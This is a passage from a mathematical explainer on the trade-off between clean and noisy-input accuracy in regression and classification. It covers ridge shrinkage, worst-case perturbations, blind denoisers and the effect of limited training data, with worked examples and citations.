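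To find the clean cost, take axes along the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, the directions in which the inputs vary without correlation. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of the inputs along direction $i$ and $w_i$ the component of $w$. The noise-optimal coefficient is $v_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\sigma^2}w_i$, which falls short of $w_i$ by $\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda_i+\sigma^2}w_i$. Squaring the shortfalls and weighting them by the variances gives the clean cost,

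$$R_0(v) - \tau^2 = \sum_i \lambda_i\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda_i+\sigma^2}\right)^2 w_i^2.$$

With the noise term $\sigma^2\|v\|^2$ included, the total error exceeds $\tau^2$ by $\sum_i \lambda_i\sigma^2w_i^2/(\lambda_i+\sigma^2)$. For the clean-optimal model, the excess is $\sigma^2\sum_i w_i^2$, which is at least as large.

### An example with two features

Suppose a wide feature with variance 1 and a narrow feature with variance 0.04 are uncorrelated, and $w = (1, 5)$. Each feature then contributes a variance of 1 to the target. Suppose also that there is no label noise and the input noise has variance $\sigma^2 = 0.04$, equal to the narrow feature's variance.

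| Ridge penalty | Coefficients | Clean error | Perturbed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean-optimal) | (1, 5) | 0 | 1.04 |
| 0.0025 | (1.00, 4.71) | 0.003 | 0.93 |
| 0.01 | (0.99, 4.00) | 0.04 | 0.72 |
| 0.04 (noise-optimal) | (0.96, 2.50) | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| 0.16 | (0.86, 1.00) | 0.66 | 0.73 |

A penalty of 0.01 achieves 64 per cent of the possible reduction in perturbed error, with only 16 per cent of the increase in clean error that the full reduction would bring. A penalty of 0.16 is too large, because both errors are higher than at 0.01.

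The trade-off curve consists of the ridge models with penalties from 0 to $\sigma^2$. The weighted sum $R_\sigma + tR_0$, where $t \ge 0$ sets the importance of clean accuracy, equals $(1+t)R_0 + \sigma^2\|v\|^2$, so the ridge model with penalty $\sigma^2/(1+t)$ minimises it. Both errors are convex in $v$, so minimising the sum for each $t$ traces the whole curve.

The features must be on the scale at which the noise has the same variance on each. Many statistics packages first divide each feature by its standard deviation, which here would make both coefficients 1 and raise the noise variance on the narrow feature from 0.04 to 1. An equal penalty would then shrink both coefficients by the same factor, even though the noise variance would be 25 times as large on the narrow feature as on the wide one.

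### Why the first gains are cheap

The clean error is flat at its minimum, but the noise term is not. Move the coefficients from $w$ to $w + hu$, where $u$ is a direction and $h$ a small step. The two parts of the perturbed error change by

$$R_0(w+hu) - R_0(w) = h^2\,u^\top\Sigma u,$$

$$\sigma^2\|w+hu\|^2 - \sigma^2\|w\|^2 = 2h\sigma^2\,w\cdot u + h^2\sigma^2\|u\|^2.$$

If $u$ points back towards zero, so that $w \cdot u$ is negative, the reduction in error from noise is proportional to $h$ while the increase in clean error is proportional to $h^2$, so a small enough step lowers the perturbed error. Unless $w$ is zero, the clean-optimal model is therefore not the best linear model for noisy inputs, however weak the noise.

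In the example, shrinking both coefficients by 1 per cent raises the clean error by 0.0002 and reduces the noise term by 0.021, about a hundred times as much. Shrinking them by 10 per cent raises the clean error by 0.02 and reduces the noise term by 0.20, only ten times as much. Shrinking only the narrow feature's coefficient by 10 per cent gives a better trade-off, because it reduces the noise term by 0.19 and raises the clean error by 0.01.

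By the same argument, raising the penalty slightly from $\alpha$ lowers the perturbed error by $\sigma^2/\alpha - 1$ times as much as it raises the clean error. With $\sigma^2 = 0.04$, this ratio is 15 at a penalty of 0.0025, 3 at 0.01 and zero at 0.04, where the curve ends.

When features are redundant, a model can sometimes reduce its noise error without raising its clean error. If the second feature is an exact copy of the first and the target equals their common value, the coefficients $(1, 0)$ and $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ both have zero clean error. Their noise terms are $\sigma^2$ and $\tfrac12\sigma^2$, because the second model averages two independent noise draws. The shortest of the clean-optimal coefficient vectors has the smallest noise term among them, and reducing the noise term further raises the clean error.

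The trade-off remains in regression even when all features have equal variance, although equal variances remove it for the two Gaussian classes. If every feature has variance 1, the noise-optimal model is $w/(1+\sigma^2)$, which points in the same direction as $w$ but is shorter. Shrinking the weights makes a regression model's predictions too small on clean inputs, but it doesn't change a linear classifier's answers.

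### Which features lose their weight

How far a coefficient shrinks depends only on the ratio of the feature's variance to the noise variance. The coefficient halves when the two are equal and nearly vanishes when the feature varies much less than the noise. The resulting increase in clean error depends on both this shrinkage and how much the feature contributes to the target, $\lambda_iw_i^2$. A low-variance feature can contribute a lot only through a large coefficient, which also amplifies noise. Clean error therefore rises most from shrinking the large coefficients of low-variance features that predict well.

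In the two-feature example, the noise-optimal model loses 0.15 per cent of the wide feature's contribution and 25 per cent of the narrow one's. Suppose a third feature has variance 0.0004 and coefficient 50, so it also contributes a variance of 1. This feature alone would add $0.04 \times 2{,}500 = 100$ to the clean-optimal model's perturbed error. The noise-optimal model cuts the coefficient to about 0.5 and loses 98 per cent of the feature's contribution.

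When features are correlated, the vulnerable direction may be the difference between two features that each vary widely. For example, the flow through a pipe may depend on the difference between two pressure readings that nearly always rise and fall together. If both readings have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.96, their variance along the direction $(x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt2$ is only 0.04, the same as the narrow feature's.

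### Worst-case perturbations

Most published trade-off curves for linear regression concern an adversary who can move each input by a distance of up to $\varepsilon$. This changes the output by at most $\varepsilon\|v\|$, and the adversary chooses the sign that adds to the existing error. The worst-case error is therefore

$$E\big(|y - v\cdot x| + \varepsilon\|v\|\big)^2 = R_0 + 2\varepsilon\|v\|\,E|y - v\cdot x| + \varepsilon^2\|v\|^2.$$

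Without the middle term, this would be the perturbed error at $\sigma = \varepsilon$. The perturbed error has no such term because Gaussian noise is as likely to reduce an error as to increase it. Setting $\sigma = \varepsilon$ matches the typical change in the output, but the noise vector is then about $\sqrt d$ times as long as the adversary's step.

When the inputs and label noise are Gaussian, the residual is also Gaussian, so $E|y - v\cdot x| = \sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sqrt{R_0} \approx 0.80\sqrt{R_0}$. The worst-case error then depends on $v$ only through $R_0$ and $\|v\|$, and it rises with both, as does the error under Gaussian noise. For either error, the best models are therefore those with the lowest clean error for their norm, which are ridge models. Both trade-off curves consist of ridge models, but they end at different penalties.

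For small perturbations, the middle term can remove the trade-off. Xing, Zhang and Cheng (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression*, measured worst-case error against the target without label noise. They proved that the model with the lowest clean error also has the lowest worst-case error for perturbations up to size $\varepsilon = \sqrt{2/\pi}\,\|w\|/\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma^{-1}w}$. Above a second, higher threshold, the model with the lowest worst-case error predicts zero for every input.

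The lower threshold exists because $w$ has no residual for the adversary to enlarge. A step of size $h$ away from $w$ raises $R_0$ in proportion to $h^2$ but raises $\sqrt{R_0}$ in proportion to $h$. The loss is then of the same order as the gain, so the argument that the first gains require only a small loss no longer holds.

The table compares the best models when every feature has variance 1, $\|w\| = 1$ and there is no label noise. In this case the thresholds are about 0.80 and 1.25.

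| Size of $\sigma$ or $\varepsilon$ | Best for Gaussian noise | Clean error | Perturbed error | Best for worst case | Clean error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $0.80\,w$ | 0.04 | 0.20 | $w$ | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | $0.50\,w$ | 0.25 | 0.50 | $0.50\,w$ | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 1.5 | $0.31\,w$ | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the two-feature example, the lower threshold is 0.163. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, just above it, the clean-optimal model has a worst-case error of 1.04, the same as its error under Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.2$. The best worst-case model lowers the worst-case error only to 0.96 and raises the clean error by 0.16. Under Gaussian noise, the error fell from 1.04 to 0.54.

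### Published trade-off curves

*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) derives the worst-case trade-off curve for Gaussian features of equal variance. Each model on the curve minimizes a weighted sum of clean and worst-case error, and is a shrunken copy of $w$. No algorithm can produce a linear model below the curve, even with unlimited data. Adversarial training, which fits a model to worst-case versions of its training inputs, approaches the curve as the number of examples per coefficient grows.

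Their plotted example has $\varepsilon = 0.5$, with the signal and label noise variances both scaled to 1. According to their formulas, the curve runs from a clean error of 1.00 and a worst-case error of 2.05 to a clean error of 1.23 and a worst-case error of 1.76. Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ gives a much shorter curve on the same problem, from a clean error of 1.00 and a perturbed error of 1.25 to 1.04 and 1.20.

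Label noise changes the best model under worst-case perturbations but not under Gaussian input noise. Without label noise, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ is below the threshold and the best worst-case model is $w$. Adding label noise shrinks the best model to about $0.52\,w$, because even the clean-optimal model then has residuals that the adversary can enlarge. Under Gaussian input noise, the best model is $0.80\,w$ with or without label noise, because the ridge solution does not depend on $\tau^2$.

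*Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues, 2021) extended the analysis to features with any covariance. The adversary can move some inputs further than others, as long as the average squared distance is at most $\varepsilon^2$. The resulting error is $(\sqrt{R_0} + \varepsilon\|v\|)^2$, and every model on the curve is either a ridge solution or zero.

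In Mehrabi and colleagues' plots for ten features, the clean-optimal end of the curve does not move as the features become more correlated. This also holds for Gaussian noise, because both errors at $w$ depend only on $\tau^2$ and $\|w\|$. At the robust end, both errors first rise and then fall as the correlation increases. Mehrabi and colleagues also found that the curve shrinks to a single point for two Gaussian classes with uncorrelated features of equal variance, which matches the result for Gaussian noise.

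Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, derived one formula that covers both kinds of adversary. It gives each training example its own perturbation budget and limits an average of the budgets. Setting the budgets equal gives adversarial training, and limiting the mean squared budget gives the error that Mehrabi and colleagues used. If the adversary's limit applies to each feature separately, the mean-square version is the square-root Lasso, an established regression method that penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients.

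### Other norms and many features

In *Robust Linear Regression*, Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023) allowed any covariance and any norm for measuring the adversary's perturbation. Their worst-case formula replaces $\|v\|$ with the dual norm, the largest change in output that a perturbation of size 1 can cause. They dropped the middle term to simplify the analysis. With the Euclidean norm, the remaining terms exactly equal the perturbed error under Gaussian noise with $\sigma = \varepsilon$.

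They proved that the true worst-case error is between 1 and about 1.80 times this simpler quantity. The noise-optimal ridge model's worst-case error is therefore at most about 1.80 times the lowest possible, and often much closer to it. In the two-feature example at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the model's worst-case error is 0.967 and the lowest possible is 0.962.

Dohmatob and Scetbon also studied when an accurate model is automatically robust. They let the $k$-th variance fall as $k^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ above 1, and the $k$-th squared coefficient as $k^{-\gamma}$. As the number of features grows, $\|w\|^2$ stays bounded if $\gamma$ is above 1 and grows without limit otherwise. When it stays bounded, the clean-optimal model is close to the best at small perturbations.

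Their conclusion also holds for Gaussian noise, where the eigenvalue formulas are exact. With 10,000 features, $\beta = 2$, no label noise, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 2$, the clean-optimal model has a perturbed error of 0.016, and the noise-optimal model has 0.015. With $\gamma = 0.5$ instead, the clean-optimal model's perturbed error is 1.99, which is worse than the 1.34 from always predicting zero. The noise-optimal model has a perturbed error of 0.056 and a clean error of 0.018. Most of the clean-optimal model's error under noise comes from thousands of low-variance directions that contribute almost nothing to its clean accuracy.

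Results for non-Euclidean perturbations are a poor guide to Gaussian noise. In another of their examples, every feature has variance 1 and the coefficients are $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13$ and so on. An adversary who can change every feature by 0.1 can shift the prediction by 0.1 times the sum of the absolute coefficients. With a million features this sum is 14.4, so the clean-optimal model's worst-case squared error is 2.07 without label noise. Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ adds only 0.016, which is $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the squared coefficients, 1.64.

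An adversary can also remove features from the best model. When the adversary's limit applies to each feature separately and the features are uncorrelated, Dohmatob and Scetbon's approximation sets a coefficient to exactly zero if $\lambda_k|w_k|$ is below a cutoff. In the two-feature example, the narrow feature drops out when the limit reaches 0.5 per feature. Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ reduces that feature's coefficient from 5 to 0.69, and no finite $\sigma$ reduces it to zero.

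The penalty should therefore match the perturbation. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that the best penalty often uses the dual of the norm that measures the perturbation, and that this choice matters more as perturbations grow. For independent Gaussian noise of equal variance, the right penalty is the squared Euclidean length of the weight vector at every noise level.

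Stopping training early can have nearly the same effect as a ridge penalty. Gradient descent from zero fits high-variance features first, so the large coefficients on low-variance features are the last to develop. *Robust Linear Regression: Gradient-descent, Early-stopping, and Beyond* (2023) reports that early stopping is almost optimal against Euclidean perturbations but can be arbitrarily far from optimal for some other norms. In the two-feature example with Gaussian noise, gradient descent with very small steps and unlimited data reaches a perturbed error of 0.540 if it stops when the narrow feature's coefficient is 2.5, compared with the ridge minimum of 0.538.

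Part of the trade-off does not depend on linearity. Bahmani (2024), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, proved that, for any model, the sum of clean and worst-case squared error is at least one third of the average squared change that the adversary can cause in the output. For Gaussian noise, the inequality $(a-b)^2 \le 2a^2 + 2b^2$ gives a similar bound,

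$$R_0 + R_\sigma \ge \tfrac12\,E\big(f(x+\delta) - f(x)\big)^2.$$

Both errors can be small only if the model's output changes little under noise. The bound does not establish whether an accurate model with such a stable output exists, and Bahmani warns against generalising from problems where a simple linear predictor is nearly optimal.

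## When one flexible model can serve both clean and noisy inputs

A linear model applies the same coefficients to every input, so they have to be a compromise between clean and noisy data. A flexible model can respond differently to inputs that look noisy. It will still be less accurate on those inputs, because noise destroys information about the target, but it does not have to be less accurate on clean ones as a result.

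### The best predictor at one noise level

Write $z = x + \delta$ for the noisy input. Many clean inputs could have produced the same $z$. The prediction with the lowest squared error is the average target over all of them, weighted by their probabilities:

$$g_\sigma(z) = E[\,y \mid x+\delta = z\,].$$

Any other model $f$ has the perturbed error

$$R_\sigma = E\,(y - g_\sigma(z))^2 + E\,(g_\sigma(z) - f(z))^2,$$

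because $y - g_\sigma(z)$ averages to zero at every $z$, which removes the cross term. The error of $g_\sigma$ itself is the irreducible loss, which no model can avoid at this noise level. The rest is the penalty for using $f$ in place of $g_\sigma$.

The irreducible loss cannot fall as $\sigma$ rises. Noise of variance 0.09 is equivalent to noise of variance 0.04 followed by independent noise of variance 0.05. Someone with the less noisy input could therefore add the extra noise, apply the best predictor for the noisier input and get the same error as it does. The best predictor for the less noisy input must do at least as well. Noise lowered the error in some earlier examples only because those models were far from optimal.

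For the sine wave $y = \sin(kx)$, we take $x$ to be uniform over one period and treat inputs a whole period apart as identical. Because all clean positions are equally common, the clean input given a noisy input $z$ is distributed as $z$ minus a Gaussian draw. The best predictor is then $g_\sigma(z) = u\sin(kz)$, with $u = \exp(-k^2\sigma^2/2)$, and its error is $\tfrac12(1-u^2)$. This error equals the noise variance of the clean-optimal model $\sin(kx)$, so the squared shift is the only avoidable part of that model's error on noisy inputs.

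In this example $g_\sigma$ equals the smoothed version of the clean-optimal model, but only because the clean inputs are evenly spread. If the only clean inputs are 0 and 10, a noisy input of 1 at $\sigma = 1$ almost certainly came from 0. The best prediction is then the average target at 0, whatever the clean-optimal model outputs near 1.

Very heavy noise can make the best predictor simple. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on pictures of digits, clothing and Japanese characters with most pixels replaced by random values. When about 90 per cent of the pixels were replaced, the networks classified clean test images about as accurately as a rule that picks the class with the most similar average image. The paper derives the same rule for very wide networks, including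 for additive noise.

### The best predictor for a mixture

Now suppose that a share $\pi$ of inputs is noisy and the model is not told which. Let $p_0(z)$ and $p_\sigma(z)$ be the probability densities of clean and noisy inputs. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input $z$ is noisy is

$$\rho(z) = \frac{\pi\,p_\sigma(z)}{(1-\pi)\,p_0(z) + \pi\,p_\sigma(z)}.$$

A prediction $g$ at $z$ has an expected avoidable error of $(1-\rho)(g - f_\star)^2 + \rho\,(g - g_\sigma)^2$, where $f_\star$ is again the clean-optimal predictor. The minimum is at

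$$g(z) = [1-\rho(z)]\,f_\star(z) + \rho(z)\,g_\sigma(z),$$

and substituting this back leaves an average cost of

$$E\big[\rho(z)\,(1-\rho(z))\,(f_\star(z) - g_\sigma(z))^2\big].$$

This is the extra loss from using one model for both kinds of input. It is zero if every input is clearly clean or clearly noisy, or if the two predictors agree on every input that could be either. The trade-off depends on how far the two input distributions overlap and how much the predictors disagree in the overlap, while the irreducible loss depends on how much information the noise hides. Raising $\pi$ from 0 to 1 moves the best model along the trade-off curve from the clean-optimal end to the noise-optimal end.

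Overlap is worst for the sine wave, because clean and noisy inputs are both uniform over the period. This means $\rho(z) = \pi$ everywhere, so an input's value gives no information about whether it is noisy. At $k\sigma = 1$, where $u = 0.61$, the best model for an equal mixture of clean and noisy inputs is $0.80\sin(kx)$. Its errors on clean and noisy inputs are both 0.019 above the minimum for each.

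### Reading the noise level from spare coordinates

Extra inputs can remove the trade-off even if they contain no information about the target. Add $m$ spare coordinates $s_1, \dots, s_m$ to the sine example, all exactly zero when the input is clean. Noise affects every coordinate, so the average square of the spare readings,

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m s_i^2,$$

estimates the noise variance, with a standard deviation of $\sigma^2\sqrt{2/m}$. The model

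$$f(x, s) = \exp(-k^2\hat\sigma^2/2)\,\sin(kx)$$

then sets its own amplitude. On a clean input $\hat\sigma = 0$, and the model returns $\sin(kx)$ exactly. On a noisy input the amplitude is close to the ideal $u$, and the extra error from misjudging it is about $u^2k^4\sigma^4/(4m)$.

| Model | Clean error | Error at $k\sigma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\sin(kx)$, clean-optimal | 0 | 0.393 |
| $0.80\sin(kx)$, best for an equal mixture | 0.019 | 0.335 |
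| $0.61\sin(kx)$, noise-optimal | 0.077 | 0.316 |
| Self-adjusting, 10 spare coordinates | 0 | 0.324 |
| Self-adjusting, 100 spare coordinates | 0 | 0.317 |

With 100 spare coordinates, the model is perfect on clean inputs and within 0.001 of the irreducible loss on noisy ones. It also works at other noise levels without retraining. If the noise level could only be zero or one known $\sigma$, a single spare coordinate would be enough, because Gaussian noise almost never leaves that coordinate at exactly zero.

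A linear model gains nothing from the spare coordinates. Their mean is zero at every noise level and they are uncorrelated with the target, so their best linear weight is zero. To benefit from them, a model must square them to estimate the noise level and then multiply the result by a function of $x$, which a linear model cannot do.

In the two-feature regression example, a model needs little nonlinearity to serve both clean and noisy inputs. If the features are Gaussian, the best predictor at each noise level is linear, with coefficients $(1, 5)$ for clean inputs and $(0.96, 2.50)$ for noisy ones. A model that switches between these two predictors according to one spare coordinate has a clean error of 0 and a perturbed error of 0.54. On the linear trade-off curve, a model with the same perturbed error has a clean error of 0.25.

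### Denoisers that are not told the noise level

In real images, smooth areas such as sky or skin can stand in for coordinates reserved for measuring noise. Most of the evidence that networks use such cues comes from denoisers, which recover a clean image from a noisy one. Many denoisers receive the noise level as an extra input, but blind denoisers receive only the image.

*Blind denoising diffusion models and the blessings of dimensionality* (Kadkhodaie, Pooladian and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best blind denoiser averages the best denoisers for all possible noise levels, weighted by the probability of each level given the noisy image. This is the mixture formula with a continuous range of levels. The paper also proves that these probabilities concentrate near the true level when the data's intrinsic dimension $k$, roughly the number of ways clean images vary, is much smaller than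 the number of pixel values $d$. The average squared relative error in the inferred $1/\sigma^2$ is then at most of order $1/d + k^2/d^2$.

They tested this with pairs of networks that differed only in whether they received the noise level. On photographs of faces and bedrooms, reduced to 80 × 80 pixels, the blind networks denoised as well as the informed ones. Giving an informed network too low a level left noise in the image, and giving it too high a level blurred the image. Since the right amount of denoising depends on the noise level, the blind networks must have been adjusting to it.

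Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Noise Conditioning Necessary for Denoising Generative Models?*, calculated the uncertainty in the inferred noise level for the simplest case, in which there is only one possible clean image. The relative error is about $1/\sqrt{2d}$, which matches the spare-coordinate example with $m = d$. For a CIFAR-10-sized image, this is 1.3 per cent. Because real images vary, they also ran a simulation with 15,000 animal photographs of 64 × 64 pixels, and the inferred levels were again tightly concentrated.

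*The Geometry of Noise* (Sahraee-Ardakan, Delbracio and Milanfar, 2026) contains the closest test of the spare-coordinate argument. They placed points from two concentric circles in spaces of 2, 8, 32 and 128 dimensions and trained networks to generate new points by removing noise in steps. Networks that were not given the noise level produced diffuse clouds in 2 dimensions but reproduced the circles cleanly in 128. In 8 and 32 dimensions, the result depended on the training target, because one common target magnifies small errors in the inferred noise level at each step. Generation is therefore a harsher test than a single prediction, where such errors cannot accumulate.

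A blind denoiser can even work at noise levels it wasn't trained on. In *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026), a compact network was trained on noise levels up to about 64 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. It reduced noise of 65 to a typical error of about 9, and noise of 200, about three times the training maximum, to about 26.

Evidence for classifiers is weaker. Tahmassebpur and colleagues trained each digit classifier at a single corruption level and found that the best training level for a given test set was close to the level in that test set. Because each network was trained at only one level, its training did not reward telling levels apart. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues mixed clean and noisy training images. As the noisy share grew, clean accuracy was fairly stable at $\sigma = 0.1$ but fell at 0.3 and 0.5. Overlap between clean and noisy inputs is an unlikely cause,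 since images with such strong noise are easy to distinguish from clean ones. Limited capacity or limited training is more plausible.

### When the noise level is hard to infer

Low dimension is the clearest obstacle to inferring the noise level from the input. When Kadkhodaie and colleagues used two-dimensional data in a two-dimensional space, the inferred levels were widely scattered and generation failed. Generation succeeded with the same kind of data in 500 dimensions. However, Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues proved that an input very close to the clean data must have little noise. This holds even in moderate dimensions, provided the data occupy at least three fewer dimensions than the input.

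Having many input dimensions does not help a model estimate the noise level if the clean data vary in ways that resemble noise. In *A statistical theory for blind denoising*, Shen (2026) studied how accurately the noise level can be estimated from a single input when the distribution of clean inputs is known exactly. For data of intrinsic dimension $k$ in $d$ input dimensions, no method can guarantee an error of smaller order than $1/d + k^2/d^2$, apart from logarithmic factors. Kadkhodaie and colleagues had previously derived the same expression. The $k^2/d^2$ term is larger once $k$ exceeds $\sqrt d$, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10.

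Shen's hardest cases are clean inputs whose own random variation is stronger in some examples than in others. Photographs of gravel or woven cloth are probably close to this, since a little extra grain could be texture or noise. Classical noise estimators therefore look for patches with little texture. If the strength of the clean variation is known and limited, a model can infer the noise level accurately even when the data vary in every dimension, because any excess variation must be noise.

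Weak noise is also hard to detect. Suppose 100 spare coordinates of clean inputs are independent and Gaussian, each with a standard deviation of 1. Noise with $\sigma = 1$ doubles their variance, and the best test for noise is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. At $\sigma = 0.1$ the variance rises by only 1 per cent, and the best test is barely better than guessing. Matching the accuracy at $\sigma = 1$ would then take nearly half a million coordinates. In *Patch-based learning of adaptive Total Variation parameter maps for blind image denoising* (2025), a network that distinguished Gaussian noise from brightness-dependent Poisson noise recognised Gaussian noise 67 per cent of the time at $\sigma = 0.1$ and 99 per cent at $\sigma = 0.14$.

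Failing to detect weak noise usually increases the loss only slightly. For a smooth target, $f_\star$ and $g_\sigma$ differ by an amount of order $\sigma^2$, so compromising between them increases the loss by an amount of order $\sigma^4$. In the sine example at $k\sigma = 0.1$, the increase is at most about 0.000003, while the irreducible loss is 0.005. Failing to detect noise is harmful when the noise is weak compared with most of the input but strong compared with one narrow, useful feature. The two best predictors then differ considerably, and the rest of the input provides little information about which to use.

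When the noise level remains uncertain, a model should weigh the possible levels instead of choosing the most likely one. *Universal Denoising without Channel Knowledge* (2026) shows that denoising with the most likely noise model is suboptimal in general, and analyses an example in which averaging over the candidate models does better.

A trained network may also fail to recognise noise at levels it has not seen. *Blind Denoiser Selection Without Noise Identification* (2026) reports a classifier that distinguished four noise types with over 99 per cent accuracy on new images at its training levels. Its accuracy fell to 39.7 per cent at withheld levels, and it was worst at Gaussian noise of 35, which lies between two of its training levels. This does not contradict the denoiser that worked well beyond its training range, because identifying the type of noise is a different task from removing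 it. But it suggests that the ability to infer noise depends heavily on the network and its training.

A model with limited capacity may be unable to use the noise level even when it is easy to infer, because the best single predictor has to represent $f_\star$, $g_\sigma$ and the rule for weighting them. A linear model is the extreme case, but a small network may also have to compromise between clean and noisy accuracy.

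### Denoising before prediction

A common alternative is to denoise the input and pass the result to a model trained on clean data. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains that the best denoiser under squared error returns $E[x \mid z]$, the average clean input $x$ given the noisy input $z$. The clean-optimal model $f_\star$ then predicts $f_\star(E[x \mid z])$. But the best prediction is $E[f_\star(x) \mid z]$, the average of $f_\star(x)$ over the possible clean inputs given $z$. The two predictions are equal if $f_\star$ is linear and usually differ otherwise.

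The average of plausible clean inputs may not be a plausible input. Suppose that the clean input is equally likely to be −1 or 1 and the target is $x^2$. For a noisy reading of 0, the average clean input is 0, so the model predicts $0^2 = 0$, although both possible clean inputs have target 1.

For small uncertainty, *DnNP* (2026) gives the gap as

$$E[f_\star(x) \mid z] - f_\star(E[x \mid z]) \approx \tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}(HC),$$

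where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f_\star$ at the average clean input and $C$ is the covariance of the possible clean inputs. The gap has the same form as the smoothing shift, with the remaining uncertainty about the input in place of the noise.

For the target $x^2$ with Gaussian inputs of variance 1 and $\sigma = 1$, the clean input given the noisy input $z$ has mean $z/2$ and variance ½. Applying the clean-optimal model directly to noisy inputs gives an error of 7. Denoising first reduces the error to 1.75, and the best predictor, $z^2/4 + \tfrac12$, reaches 1.5, so denoising removes most of the avoidable error in this case.

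Missing data raise the same problem. Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021), in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?*, proved that filling each gap with its expected value and then applying the clean-optimal model is not optimal in general. They showed that the extra error is at most a quarter of the squared product of curvature and remaining variance. In the example above, this expression equals the actual extra error of 0.25. They also proved that retraining a sufficiently flexible model on the filled-in data is optimal for almost every way of filling the gaps, although the function it has to learn may contain jumps. In the noisy example, a model retrained on the denoised value $z/2$ only has to learn to square it and add ½.

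Another remedy is to average the predictions over several possible clean inputs. *DnNP* does this with neural processes, which are networks that learn from many small related data sets. It used data from 34 air-quality sensors in Brookline, Massachusetts, to predict particle pollution at sensors withheld from the network. With location and humidity as inputs, modelling the input noise reduced the root-mean-square error to 0.320, from 0.457 for an ordinary neural process trained on the same readings. In theory, a flexible model trained on noisy readings can learn the best average prediction without a denoiser. The paper's proof that a gap is unavoidable concerns the ordinary model's fixed estimate of its own uncertainty, so the lower error probably reflects easier learning.

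*Joint Enhancement and Classification using Coupled Diffusion Models of Signals and Logits* (2026) proposes refining the signal and the classifier's scores together, so class information can guide the cleaning.

No form of denoising can improve on the best predictor for the noisy input, because the denoised input contains no information that the noisy one lacks. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove this for two-class problems and examine why denoising still helps in practice. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 images with noise of $\sigma = 0.25$ or 0.4 in both the training and test sets. Denoising the images first reduced the error rate, and the maximum benefit was larger at $\sigma = 0.25$. The denoiser had been trained on 15,000 separate clean images without labels, so it supplied knowledge that the classifier would otherwise have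 had to learn from its noisy examples. The relative benefit first grew with the number of labelled images and then shrank, as their theory predicts for a classifier that approaches the best possible one.

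## How limited training data raises the cost of noise

A model fitted to limited data has errors in its coefficients. These errors reduce its accuracy on clean inputs and also change how much input noise affects its predictions. For least squares, both effects have exact formulas.

### The expected error with n examples

Suppose there are $n$ training examples with $d$ independent standard Gaussian features, and the targets are $y = w\cdot x$ plus label noise of variance $\zeta^2$ (written $\tau^2$ in earlier formulas). The training inputs are clean. Let $X$ be the $n \times d$ matrix of training inputs and $\varepsilon$ the list of label-noise values. For $n > d$, the least-squares coefficients are

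$$\hat w = w + (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top\varepsilon.$$

They are correct on average, and for fixed training inputs their covariance is $\zeta^2(X^\top X)^{-1}$. For Gaussian features the inverse matrix averages $I/(n-d-1)$ when $n > d+1$, so the expected squared error of the coefficients is

$$E\|\hat w - w\|^2 = \zeta^2V, \qquad V = \frac{d}{n-d-1}.$$

Each feature has variance 1, so $\zeta^2V$ is also the variance over training sets of a prediction at a clean test input. The clean error, averaged over training sets, is therefore $\zeta^2(1+V)$. Because the coefficient errors average to zero, the squared length of $\hat w$ averages $\|w\|^2 + \zeta^2V$. Input noise adds $\sigma^2$ times this length, which gives

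$$R_\sigma = \zeta^2(1+V) + \sigma^2\big(\|w\|^2 + \zeta^2V\big).$$

With $d = 100$, $\zeta^2 = \|w\|^2 = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, input noise adds 0.50 to the test error at $n = 200$ training examples and 3.03 at $n = 110$. With unlimited data it would add 0.25.

The same formula can be written as $\zeta^2 + \sigma^2\|w\|^2 + (1+\sigma^2)\,\zeta^2V$. The first two terms are the perturbed error of the true coefficients $w$, and the last is the error added by limited data, which input noise multiplies by $1+\sigma^2$. Label noise in the test targets raises only the clean error, while label noise in the training targets changes the fitted coefficients, which raises both the clean error and the model's sensitivity to input noise.

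Limited data still add $\zeta^2V$ to the clean error when the feature covariance $\Sigma$ is not the identity. Coefficients on low-variance features have larger errors, but the smaller variation in those features offsets this in the clean error. Input noise has the same variance on every feature, so the larger errors are not offset in the noise term, where $V$ becomes $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{-1})/(n-d-1)$. If 10 of the 100 features had variance 0.04 instead of 1, the coefficient errors at $n = 200$ would add 0.86 to the noise term, up from 0.25.

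### The peak near n = d

Both the clean error and the noise term become very large when the number of examples is close to the number of features. For each principal direction of the training inputs, let $s^2$ be the sum of the inputs' squared components along that direction. The label noise gives the coefficient in that direction an error of variance $\zeta^2/s^2$. At $n = 110$ and $d = 100$, $s^2$ averages 110 over the directions, but the smallest value is typically a few tenths. The training inputs barely constrain the coefficient in that direction, so fitting the label noise makes it large. New inputs and input noise vary as much in that direction as in any other, so the large coefficient raises both the clean error and the noise term.

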